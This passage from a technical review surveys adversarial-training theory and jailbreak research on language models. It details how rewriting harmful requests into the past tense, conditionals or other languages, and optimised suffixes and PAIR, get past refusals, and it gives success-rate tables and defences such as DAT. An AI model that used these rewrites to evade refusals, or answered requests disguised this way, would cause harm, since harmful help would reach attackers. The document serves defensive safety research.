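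They also trained networks on subsets of different sizes. With SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 images of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. The research on harmful prompts lacks this kind of experiment. The SVHN result supports the view more directly than the theorem does, because it doesn't assume Gaussian data.

### A setting where the gap disappears

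The same paper contains a strong reason not to generalise from the theorem. Schmidt and colleagues also study the Bernoulli model, in which every coordinate of a point $x$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The centre $\mu$ has the same form, and each coordinate of $x$ agrees with that of $y\mu$ with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$. When $\tau$ is about $d^{-1/4}$, one example is still enough to achieve an error of at most 1% on the ordinary task.

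Linear classifiers, which decide by a weighted sum of the coordinates, again need on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples to become robust, ignoring logarithms. But the learner can avoid this by replacing each coordinate with $+1$ if it is zero or more and with $-1$ otherwise before classifying. An attacker who can change each coordinate by less than 1 cannot flip the sign of a $+1$ or a $-1$, so this thresholding restores the original point exactly. One example is then enough for robustness too.

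Thresholding also worked on real images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which most pixels are almost fully black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues added a thresholding layer to their network, it needed significantly fewer digits to become robust. The same idea made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values. So the number of examples that robustness requires depends on the structure of the data and on whether the learner can use it.

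### Unlabelled and generated images

Even where robustness requires more examples, the additional ones may not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) showed this for the same Gaussian model in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Their method, self-training, first trains an ordinary classifier on the few labelled examples. This classifier then guesses labels for a large unlabelled set, and a second classifier learns from the guesses. Some guesses are wrong, but if enough are right, averaging over many examples preserves the signal and reduces the noise. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently reached the same conclusion, and the number of examples it requires matches the result of Schmidt and colleagues up to constant factors.

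The unlabelled examples have to be relevant. Carmon and colleagues showed that if only a fraction $\alpha$ of them contain any signal, the number of relevant examples must grow by a factor of $1/\alpha$. If one example in ten is relevant, this means ten times as many relevant examples and a hundred times as many in total.

On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the 50,000 labelled ones. Robust accuracy reached 62.5%, compared with 57.4% for the best earlier method. Ordinary self-training on the same photographs, without adversarial training, gave a robust accuracy of 0%. On SVHN, replacing the guessed labels with the true ones added at most one percentage point, so almost all of the benefit came from the additional images.

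Later work replaced the additional photographs with generated ones. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) reached 60.6% with synthetic images, slightly above the 59.53% of earlier work that had used extra real photographs. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, raised this to 70.69% with a better image generator. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, list results for different numbers of generated images:

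| Generated images | Network | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 layers | 55.3% |
| 1 million | 28 layers | 64.0% |
| 20 million | 28 layers | 67.3% |
| 50 million | 70 layers, and wider | 70.7% |

The networks and the length of training differ, so not all of the improvement is due to the number of images. The only real photographs the generator learned from were those in CIFAR-10, so 50,000 photographs could support a higher robust accuracy than the 47% reached in 2018.

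This weakens the view that robustness requires collecting more photographs, but the networks still had to train on millions of images. The returns also diminish. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% with 300 million generated images. Their fitted formula for how robustness grows with network size and the amount and quality of data levels off near 90%. People also score about 90% on the attacked images, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching this level with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 powerful processors.

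More data does not always reduce the side effects of adversarial training. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, compared the accuracy of robust and ordinary classifiers when nobody attacks them. In their Gaussian model, the robust classifier's disadvantage first grows with the number of examples and shrinks only later. If the attacker can change each coordinate by more than the signal in it, the disadvantage never shrinks. The closest parallel in language models is over-refusal, which more harmful prompts might also fail to reduce.

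### Does the argument carry over to language models?

Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 77 papers on how training data affects robustness. They agree that robust models need more examples than merely accurate ones, but warn that most of the theory rests on very simple artificial distributions and that most of the experiments use only images.

Part of the Gaussian model fits chat models fairly well. Refusing or complying is roughly a choice between two classes, and a language model represents a prompt as a point in a high-dimensional space. CAT and LAT make bounded changes to such points during training, so the theorem is most relevant to those changes.

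The theorem does not cover rewrites of a prompt. Translating "Tell me how to steal my neighbour's bike" into French changes nearly every token, so the result is far from the original in the theorem's sense. Schmidt and colleagues studied only changes of at most $\varepsilon$ per coordinate and left other kinds of change to future work. Robustness to rewrites could require more or fewer examples than their formula gives, and only experiments with language can show how models handle rewrites.

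Text resembles the Bernoulli model in one way, because prompts consist of discrete tokens. A system could undo a small shift in a token's vector by replacing it with the vector of the nearest real token, much as thresholding restores a black or white pixel. But this would not help against jailbreaks, because rewritten prompts and optimised suffixes already consist of real tokens.

The biggest difference is the information the learner starts with. The lower limit holds because $\mu$ is random and the learner can infer it only from examples. Schmidt and colleagues noted that an algorithm with prior information about $\mu$ could avoid the limit. A pretrained language model has been trained on a great deal of text about crime, weapons and fraud before its safety training begins. ReFAT relies on the fact that chat models represent harmfulness largely along one direction. If the model already represents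 something like $\mu$, safety training only needs to make the model use it under attack, rather than learn it from harmful prompts.

How many harmful prompts that takes is an open question, and Yu and colleagues didn't test whether ReFAT would work as well with fewer.

The formula also says little about absolute numbers. Carmon and colleagues give a more general version, in which the ordinary task takes $n_0$ examples and the robust one takes about

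$$n_0\cdot\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Take $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 1/4$. If the ordinary task takes one example, the robust task takes about 63. If the ordinary task takes 100, the robust task takes about 625, which is only six times as many. The multiple shrinks as the ordinary task gets harder. Nobody knows what values of $d$, $\varepsilon$ and the constants would describe a chat model, so the formula cannot tell a developer whether to collect 500 harmful prompts or 50,000.

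The theorem therefore makes it plausible that robustness requires more examples than plain refusal does, but it gives no reason to think that thousands of harmful prompts are necessary.

### Theory made for language models

More recent theory deals with transformers, the type of network behind today's chat models. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked how long the adversarial suffixes in training need to be. Long suffixes make stronger attacks, but finding them takes more memory and time.

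Their proof concerns a single-layer transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention that learns in-context linear regression. Each prompt contains $N$ worked examples $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i = v\cdot x_i$ for some hidden vector $v$, followed by a new $x$ whose $y$ the model must predict. Because $v$ differs from prompt to prompt, the model must infer it from the examples. The attacker appends $M$ further examples and distorts each $x_i$ among them by a limited amount, much as a jailbreaker appends a suffix of $M$ tokens.

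Fu and colleagues trained this model, on paper, against suffixes of length $M_{\text{train}}$ and bounded its error against suffixes of length $M_{\text{test}}$:

$$R \;\le\; O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right).$$

If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, the last term grows 16-fold. Doubling the length of the training suffix cancels this out, because $2^4$ is also 16, so the training length only has to grow with the square root of the attack length.

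This bound does not include the number of training prompts. $N$ is the number of worked examples inside one prompt, and the training loss is an average over every possible task, as if the model had unlimited training data. This assumption removes the problem that Schmidt and colleagues studied, since a model with unlimited data cannot overfit.

Fu and colleagues then tested the prediction on five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained every model on the HarmBench training set and varied the length of the suffixes. Training with 20-token suffixes lowered the success of suffix attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in all experiments. When the test used the same kind of attack as the training, success rates rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. For other kinds of suffix attack, the pattern held on only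 some models. Training took 18 to 20 hours with 50-token suffixes, compared with 12 to 14 hours with 20-token suffixes.

Lengthening the training suffixes did little against PAIR, which uses an attacker model instead of a suffix. PAIR's success rate against a Vicuna model was 84% before adversarial training, 53% after training with 5-token suffixes, 42% with 20 tokens and 55% with 50. Fu and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of attack may work through different mechanisms. If so, making one kind of adversarial example harder does not replace training on a wider variety.

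Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, used a similar model to explain why CAT works at all. CAT alters token vectors during training, yet the trained model also resists attacks made of real text. To study this, they gave the linear transformer an embedding matrix, which converts each input into an internal vector, as a language model does with its tokens. Training distorts the internal vectors by up to $\varepsilon$, while the attacker distorts $M$ of the $N$ original inputs by up to $\rho$. They proved that

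$$R \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i s_i^4}{s_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right) + O(1),$$

where the $s_i$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its inputs in different directions, and $s_{\min}$ is the smallest of them. For a given matrix, a larger $\varepsilon$ lowers the bound, so training against bigger distortions of the internal vectors should protect against attacks on the inputs. The proof assumes that the internal vectors have no more dimensions than the inputs. As in the earlier proof, the training loss is an average over all tasks, and the number of training prompts plays no part.

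The bound is also lower when no singular value is very large or very small. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty to CAT that pushes the singular values closer together, and tried it on six language models. On a Llama 2 model, the success rate of PAIR fell from 13.4% with plain CAT to 4.6%, with almost no loss of usefulness. On Vicuna, the penalty raised the score for helpful answers from 36.7% to 65.1%, but PAIR's success rate also rose, from 7.8% to 16.0%. On a Llama 3.1 model, the helpfulness score fell from 45.7% to 29.7% with no clear gain in robustness. Changing the strength of the penalty made little consistent difference. The experiments modestly support the theory but don't test its main prediction, because Fu and Wang kept $\varepsilon$ the same throughout. They also used the same supply of harmful prompts, HarmBench's training collection, with and without the penalty.

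Other theory concerns computation. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, studied classifiers built on language models and proved that correcting only the last token's activations is not enough, because attention can carry an attack's effects over from earlier tokens. Their method, which corrects a longer stretch of tokens and searches for attacks on a slimmed-down copy of the model, reduced the computation per training step by 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness. Hu and colleagues' bound for generated prompts is more directly about data, and is best discussed with their method for producing those prompts.

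## The view that training prompts cover too little of ordinary language

The wording of harmful prompts may matter more than their number. Training prompts are mostly commands. Hu and colleagues argue that because other wordings are poorly covered, an adversarially trained model can withstand an elaborate optimised string and still comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. If they are right, training on ten thousand blunt commands could leave a model about as vulnerable to rewording as training on one thousand, and a smaller but more varied set might fix the problem.

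### What "in-distribution" means

Hu and colleagues describe these rewrites as "in-distribution", while Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion, in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, describe them as "out-of-distribution". The two descriptions are compatible because they refer to different distributions. Hu and colleagues mean ordinary language, where questions about the past are common. Andriushchenko and Flammarion mean the examples that teach a model to refuse, where such questions are probably rare. The rewrites cause trouble because they are likely in ordinary language but missing from the training set. Gibberish suffixes are unlikely in ordinary language, and also in the training set unless the developer adds them, as in R2D2.

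Hu and colleagues put the contrast in terms of probabilities. Take all the exchanges in natural language that contain a harmful answer, and let $\tilde q(x)$ be the probability that the prompt in such an exchange is $x$. Let $\tilde p_\theta(x)$ be the corresponding quantity for one particular model. A prompt is data-specific if $\tilde q(x)$ is high. It is model-specific if $\tilde q(x)$ is low and

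$$\tilde q(x) < \tilde p_\theta(x),$$

so that the prompt goes with harmful answers in this model more than it does in ordinary language.

Data-specific prompts should work on many models, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion's figures fit this. Suffixes optimised on the Vicuna model succeeded on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% against the newer GPT-4o. As scored by the same judge, past-tense rewrites succeeded on 47% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% against GPT-4o. OpenAI had apparently fixed the known weakness to suffixes but not the weakness to past-tense rewrites.

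### The tense study

Andriushchenko and Flammarion took the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench and had a language model turn each one into a question about the past. They made up to 20 attempts per behaviour and counted a success if any attempt obtained a harmful answer. They then did the same with the future tense. These are the attack success rates according to GPT-4, one of their three judges:

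| Model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 59% | 74% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 56% | 78% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6% | 39% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 42% | 83% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 45% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 94% | 98% |

Repetition explains only part of the increase. A single past-tense attempt succeeded on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o. But the size of the effect depends on the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, instructed to count only answers with specific details, the past-tense success rate was 65% for GPT-4o and 56% for R2D2. With a rule-based judge, the rates were 73% and 79%.

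R2D2, the only adversarially trained model in the table, did worst. Its training against optimised suffixes did not protect it from rewrites. But R2D2 also answered 23% of the direct requests, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test the model it was made from, so the table can't show whether adversarial training helped a little, did nothing or made matters worse.

The rewrites worked almost every time on requests about hacking, fraud, economic harm and government decisions, but less well on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain more telltale words, which are enough to trigger a refusal. They also found the attack less effective on very specific tasks, such as writing a poem in praise of a particular event, than on requests for general knowledge. The weaker results may be partly because a question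 about the past is a poor substitute for some requests. For example, an account of how people used to harass each other is of little use to someone who wants a harassing message.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two hypotheses for why the future tense worked less well. Refusal training may include more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, in which case the difference comes from what the training covers. Alternatively, models may treat questions about the past as more innocent because they resemble questions about history. The researchers don't decide between the two.

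### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 attacks under the same conditions. On six models accessed through an API, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, past-tense rewrites succeeded 19.0% of the time on average, against 10.3% for direct requests. Part of this difference could come from extra attempts, since the attack allowed up to five.

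Rewriting also made some requests fail that had succeeded when asked directly. These were 5.7% of the requests, compared with 14.3% that succeeded only after rewriting. On five smaller open models, the losses were larger than the gains, and the average success rate fell from 36.0% to 31.0%. These models already answered many harmful requests when asked directly, so rewriting had less room to raise the success rate.

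Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, found a much larger effect. They wrote 60 requests about harms familiar in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes and cheating in exams, and tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus in English and Hausa. The models gave harmful answers to 84.4% of past-tense requests, 60.0% of present-tense requests and 42.8% of future-tense requests. All three models gave harmful answers most often in the past tense.

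The 60.0% calls for caution because these models answered most of the requests even without any disguise, so they may not have learned to refuse this kind of request at all. The results are better evidence that safety training covers some subjects poorly than that changing the tense still gets past a firm refusal. The figures from Hong and colleagues are more informative about the effect of tense, and they suggest that the past tense still helps an attacker, but much less than it did in 2024.

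### The repair experiment

If the failure comes from wordings missing from the training prompts, adding those wordings should fix it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They randomly chose 50 of the 100 behaviours for training and kept the other 50 for testing. They paired 394 past-tense rewrites of the training behaviours with a short refusal, then mixed in different numbers of ordinary conversations while keeping the 394 rewrites the same. The numbers of conversations below are approximate, calculated from the proportions they give.

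| Share of rewrites in the mix | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

Fine-tuning on fifty behaviours, with about eight rewrites each, was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse almost all past-tense requests for behaviours that were not in the fine-tuning data. The model already refused direct requests for nearly all of the behaviours, so it only had to extend its refusals to another kind of wording, not learn what was harmful. Extending refusals in this way evidently takes far fewer than thousands of harmful prompts.

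The drawback was over-refusal, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured on 100 harmless requests about similar topics. Every run used the same harmful examples, so the rise in over-refusal from 6% to 61% comes from having fewer ordinary conversations. The 2% mix looks like the best compromise. Its attack success rate was close to that of Llama 3 8B (27%), which refused 19% of the same harmless requests.

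The model may have learned to refuse most "how did people" questions about anything that sounds risky, including those a historian might ask, which would make the result less impressive. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report no test on harmless questions about the past, which would have shown whether this happened. They also tested the repaired models only on past-tense rewrites and direct requests, so a repaired model could still fail when someone phrases the request as a hypothetical or in some other way that the training prompts don't include.

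### Other grammatical forms

The past tense is one of several weaknesses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's rewrites changed the tense of requests and also turned commands into questions. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) separated these two changes by putting each of JailbreakBench's requests into eight grammatical forms, including commands, statements, conditionals, and questions in the present, past and future tense. They tested 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, giving each model ten chances to produce a harmful answer.

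Every model was most vulnerable to the conditional form, which raised the attack success rate by 15 to 71 percentage points compared with commands. Larger models were not reliably safer. In three of the eight model families, the gap between the two forms was wider in the larger model.

Klerings and colleagues also examined the training data of three families of open models. Depending on the family and the stage of training, 59% to 87% of the prompts ended in a command rather than a question. At least 96% were in the active voice.

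To test whether this imbalance causes the problem, the researchers fine-tuned three versions of a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and no previous chat training, then compared the success rates. Safety examples made up 1% of the data for two of the versions. One had safety examples worded only as commands, and the other had them in a mixture of forms. The third version had no safety examples.

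| Form of the harmful request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |
| Noun phrase in place of the verb | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

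This is the best evidence for the coverage view, because the training method stayed the same and only the wording of the safety examples changed. The success rate, averaged over the eight forms, was 41% after training on commands and 12% after training on the mixture. The model's scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

The table also helps explain the tense study. When the training prompts were commands, present-tense questions succeeded 38% of the time and past-tense questions 58%. Much of the apparent effect of tense therefore came from phrasing the request as a question, although the past tense added to it.

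Mixed training reduced the worst-case success rate from 85%, for conditionals, to 23%, for plain commands. Klerings and colleagues report the worst-case fall as 85% to 8%, but both of those figures are for conditionals. They suggest that plain commands were the worst form after mixed training because the mixture contained fewer harmful commands, while most of the harmless data still consisted of commands to obey. Spreading a fixed number of examples over more forms leaves fewer for each, so better coverage may require more prompts, at least up to a point.

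Two other findings fit the coverage view less well. With no safety examples, the model gave harmful answers to 38% of commands but 90% of conditionals, so the forms differed even before refusal training could cover them unevenly. And in two of the three families whose data Klerings and colleagues examined, Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, the safety prompts were more evenly divided between commands and questions than the rest of the data, yet the models were still vulnerable. Klerings and colleagues attribute this to the large number of harmless commands in the remaining data, which they think ties refusal to commands. But they also use the harmless commands to explain why their own model became more likely to obey harmful ones, and it isn't obvious how the same data could have both effects. Still, it seems clear that the harmless examples matter too, and that balancing only the harmful prompts may not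 be enough.

### Translation

If missing wordings were all that mattered, translation should be an even better attack than a change of tense, since it replaces nearly every word. It did work well in a 2023 test cited by Said and Sani, where translation into languages with little training data succeeded 79% of the time against GPT-4.

But refusals often carry over to other languages without special training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite two studies from 2024 in which training in English also changed behaviour in other languages. They suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly across languages, so a refusal learned in English applies to the others, whereas different tenses need different representations.

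More recent results are similar for widely spoken languages. When Hong and colleagues translated requests into Spanish and French, the average success rate on the six API models was 9.0%, slightly below the 10.3% for direct requests in English. Developers may have included Spanish and French prompts in their safety training. On the five smaller models, translation roughly halved the success rate, from 36.0% to 18.4%. Hong and colleagues warn that such falls can mean that a model failed to carry out the altered task rather than that it became safer.

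Hausa, which has far less text for models to learn from, gave different results for different models. Said and Sani had native speakers write the Hausa versions, and report the share of safe answers:

| Model | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.4% | 27.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 37.1% | 44.6% |

Only GPT-5.1 was less safe in Hausa than in English, mainly for present-tense requests, where the share of safe answers fell from 61.7% to 30.0%. For past-tense requests, the share was already so low in English (16.7%) that Hausa made almost no difference. Said and Sani think Claude refuses more in Hausa because it is less certain what the request means, but they did not test this.

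A model can therefore respond safely to a wording that is rare in the safety data. The coverage view has to measure distance by how the model represents a prompt, not just by which words the prompt contains. A Spanish translation may then be closer to the English original than an English rewording as a conditional is.

### Too few wordings, or the wrong rule?

The tense results may instead have a different cause. A model may detect that a request is harmful but answer anyway because it has learned that questions about history are acceptable. The problem would then be the rule it learned rather than a failure to recognise unfamiliar wording.

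The reasoning models in the tense study provide some evidence for this. In successful attacks on o1-mini and o1-preview, the summary of the model's reasoning mentioned that the request might be harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question was about the past. Many of its answers were vaguer than the attacker would want, so the decision to answer was not always a bad one. These summaries are suggestive, but they may not reflect what determined the answer.

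Evidence from models' internal activations also supports this view. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's activations at the end of the user's request with those just before the model starts its answer. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled those for other harmful requests. Just before the answer, they resembled those for requests that the model was going to accept.

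Zhao and colleagues then changed the model's activations directly while asking it whether harmless requests could cause harm. Pushing the activations in the direction associated with harmfulness tended to change the answer from no to yes, while pushing them in the direction associated with refusal tended to leave it at no. Removing the refusal direction, as ReFAT does, may therefore remove the tendency to refuse while the model still represents the request as harmful. This complicates the usual account of ReFAT, in which removing that direction hides the request's harmfulness. *HARC* (2026) also found that the two directions diverge in some layers, in models from five families.

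Zhao and colleagues studied suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates, but not changes of tense. Klerings and colleagues did study tense. They built a simple classifier that used a model's activations to tell harmful commands from harmless ones, and applied it to the other grammatical forms. Its accuracy was modest, but it stayed at about 70% on every form, including commands, even though the attack success rate changed a great deal. This also counts against the idea that models fail on the past tense because they represent its meaning too differently.

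Next they looked for what does change, and in a small Gemma model they found an internal feature that responds to commands. Strengthening it made the model refuse every harmful request not phrased as a command that it had previously answered. Strengthening random features did so only 18% of the time. Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Weakening it made the model give harmful answers to only 8% of harmful commands. The model seems to have learned something like "refuse if the request is harmful and is a command", with harmfulness mattering more.

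Models may treat questions about history as harmless, but that cannot explain all of these results, because conditionals and present-tense questions, which are not about history, also get past refusals. It could still explain why the past tense works better than the present. But the Llama model without safety examples also gave more harmful answers to past-tense questions than to present-tense ones (86% against 69%), so at least some of that difference exists before a model has learned any rule about refusing.

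The evidence fits a combination of the two explanations better than either alone. Models usually detect the harm but apply too narrow a rule, partly because they learned it from examples that are too uniform. More varied prompts can broaden the rule without teaching the model anything new about harm, as they did for Klerings and colleagues. Andriushchenko and Flammarion needed only 394 rewrites to fix one kind of wording, but nobody has a complete list of every kind that would need fixing. Klerings and colleagues consider it unrealistic to build a perfectly balanced dataset, so they present their mixture as evidence about the cause and not as a general fix.

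## Generating the missing prompts from a small seed set

A language model might be able to generate the kinds of wording that training should cover, even if nobody can list them all. Hu and colleagues built distributional adversarial training (DAT) on this idea. DAT starts from a small set of harmful answers, generates varied prompts that would naturally lead to each one, and applies CAT to those prompts. Wang and colleagues had similarly made image classifiers more robust by training them on generated photographs.

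### How DAT works

Hu and colleagues attribute the failures of adversarial training to two errors. The training prompts poorly cover the prompts that people could write, and the search for the worst case misses the most damaging alteration of a given prompt. CAT and LAT reduce only the second error, because they search close to each training prompt.

Reducing the first error requires prompts from $q(x\mid y)$, the distribution of prompts $x$ that would naturally come before a given harmful answer $y$. Most language models write from left to right, so they are poorly suited to working backwards from an answer to a prompt. A diffusion language model instead learns to fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so a researcher can fix the answer and have the model fill in the prompt. Researchers call this inpainting.

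DAT prepares its data in three steps:

- Take a harmful answer for each behaviour from HarmBench's training set.
- Have LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, generate 1,000 candidate prompts for each answer.
- Try the candidates on the model that is about to be trained, have a judge score its replies, and keep the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour.

This gives 1,600 prompts in all, which implies 100 behaviours. Training then minimises

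$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}},\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,\,y,\,y_{\text{refusal}})\Big]+\lambda\,L_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}}$ is the set of harmful answers, $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model's distribution, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ combines the toward and away losses. The average over generated prompts deals with coverage, and the maximum over $\delta$ is CAT's usual search.

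Hu and colleagues also changed CAT itself. They took the retain loss from LAT, removed the cut-offs on the toward and away losses, and put practically no limit on the size of the alterations, so only the number of search steps constrains it. They made the same changes to the version of CAT they compared DAT with.

### What the theorem guarantees

Hu and colleagues proved that training on generated prompts can stand in for training on natural ones if the generator is accurate enough. Let $R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)$ be the average worst-case loss when harmful answers follow their natural distribution but the prompts come from the generator. Suppose that the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and that

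$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid y),\,p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot\mid y)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no prompts in common. Then

$$\big|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big|\le 2M\varepsilon.$$

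The proof starts with a single harmful answer, for which the two risks are averages of the same loss over two distributions of prompts. Because the loss stays between $-M$ and $M$, these averages differ by at most $2M$ times the total variation distance between the distributions. Averaging over the harmful answers gives the result.

With $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two risks differ by at most 0.2. A model with an average worst-case loss of 0.05 on generated prompts would therefore have a loss of at most 0.25 on natural ones. If $\varepsilon$ were close to 1, the bound would be close to 2, which is almost useless because two numbers between $-1$ and 1 cannot differ by more than 2. Hu and colleagues did not estimate $\varepsilon$ for LLaDA, which would be hard because nobody can write down the natural distribution $q$.

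The theorem also leaves out several features of the actual training. $R_{\text{diff}}$ is an average over everything the generator could write, but training uses 16 prompts per behaviour. The bound does not show how many samples are enough, a question Schmidt and colleagues studied. Those 16 are also the most effective of 1,000, so their distribution differs from the one in the theorem. The theorem assumes that harmful answers occur as often as in natural language, but in training they come from a dataset of about 100 behaviours. Even a perfect prompt generator would not help with a kind of harm that is missing from those answers.

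The assumption of a bounded loss also fails, because the away loss has no lower bound and Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs that might have bounded it. They note that clipping the loss would satisfy the assumption, but they trained their main models without clipping.

Another weakness is that the guarantee only covers an average over prompts. Suppose 5% of natural harmful prompts are in the past tense and the generator never produces one. If it is otherwise accurate, $\varepsilon$ is only 0.05, and the guarantee looks strong. But the model could still fail on every past-tense prompt, and an attacker who discovers this will use only those prompts.

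### Results on Llama 3

Hu and colleagues tested each defence on the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, using five attacks. These were optimised suffixes, the attacker model PAIR, random variation, repeated direct requests, and inpainting, which uses prompts from a diffusion model. The "any attack" column gives the share of behaviours for which at least one of the five succeeded. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

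| Defence | Suffixes | PAIR | Random variation | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| DAT without the search | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
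| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

DAT cut attacks' worst-case success rate to less than half that of the next best defence, MixAT. Over-refusal rose substantially, with compliance on XSTest's safe prompts falling from 66% to 46%, but it rose as much with CAT and MixAT. Circuit breakers kept a high score partly because their training data included XSTest. General knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, DAT's worst-case rate was 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT and 93% for CAT. Its XSTest compliance on that model was 46%, between MixAT's 39% and CAT's 54%.

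### Which parts of DAT matter

The row without the search is an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Hu and colleagues trained on the generated prompts but left out CAT's search for worst-case alterations. The model resisted most inpainting attacks, which succeeded 23% of the time, but random variation succeeded 88% of the time. Adding the search reduced the success rate of random variation to 0% but did not help against inpainting, which succeeded 32% of the time. This supports the division into two errors, because varied prompts and worst-case search protected the model against different attacks.

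Another ablation comes close to the experiment that research on harmful prompts has lacked. Hu and colleagues kept the behaviours the same and varied the number of prompts generated for each one. Inpainting succeeded 54% of the time with one prompt per behaviour and 22% with 16, while XSTest compliance stayed at about 40%. More wordings therefore helped even without new kinds of harm. Even with one prompt per behaviour, about 100 well-chosen prompts gave more protection against inpainting than CAT did in the main comparison (54% against 88%), although the CAT model was somewhat more willing to answer safe requests. The experiment does not show how few behaviours would be enough, since that number never changed.

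The choice of prompts mattered at least as much as their number. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective candidates per behaviour instead of the 16 most effective, inpainting succeeded 61% of the time instead of 22%. Training on those 16 poor prompts also protected the model less than training on one good prompt. They conclude that training prompts must be natural triggers for harmful answers. But the filter selects prompts that work on one particular model, so the comparison doesn't separate how natural a prompt is from how well it gets past that model's refusals. Testing natural prompts that the model already refuses would help to separate the two.

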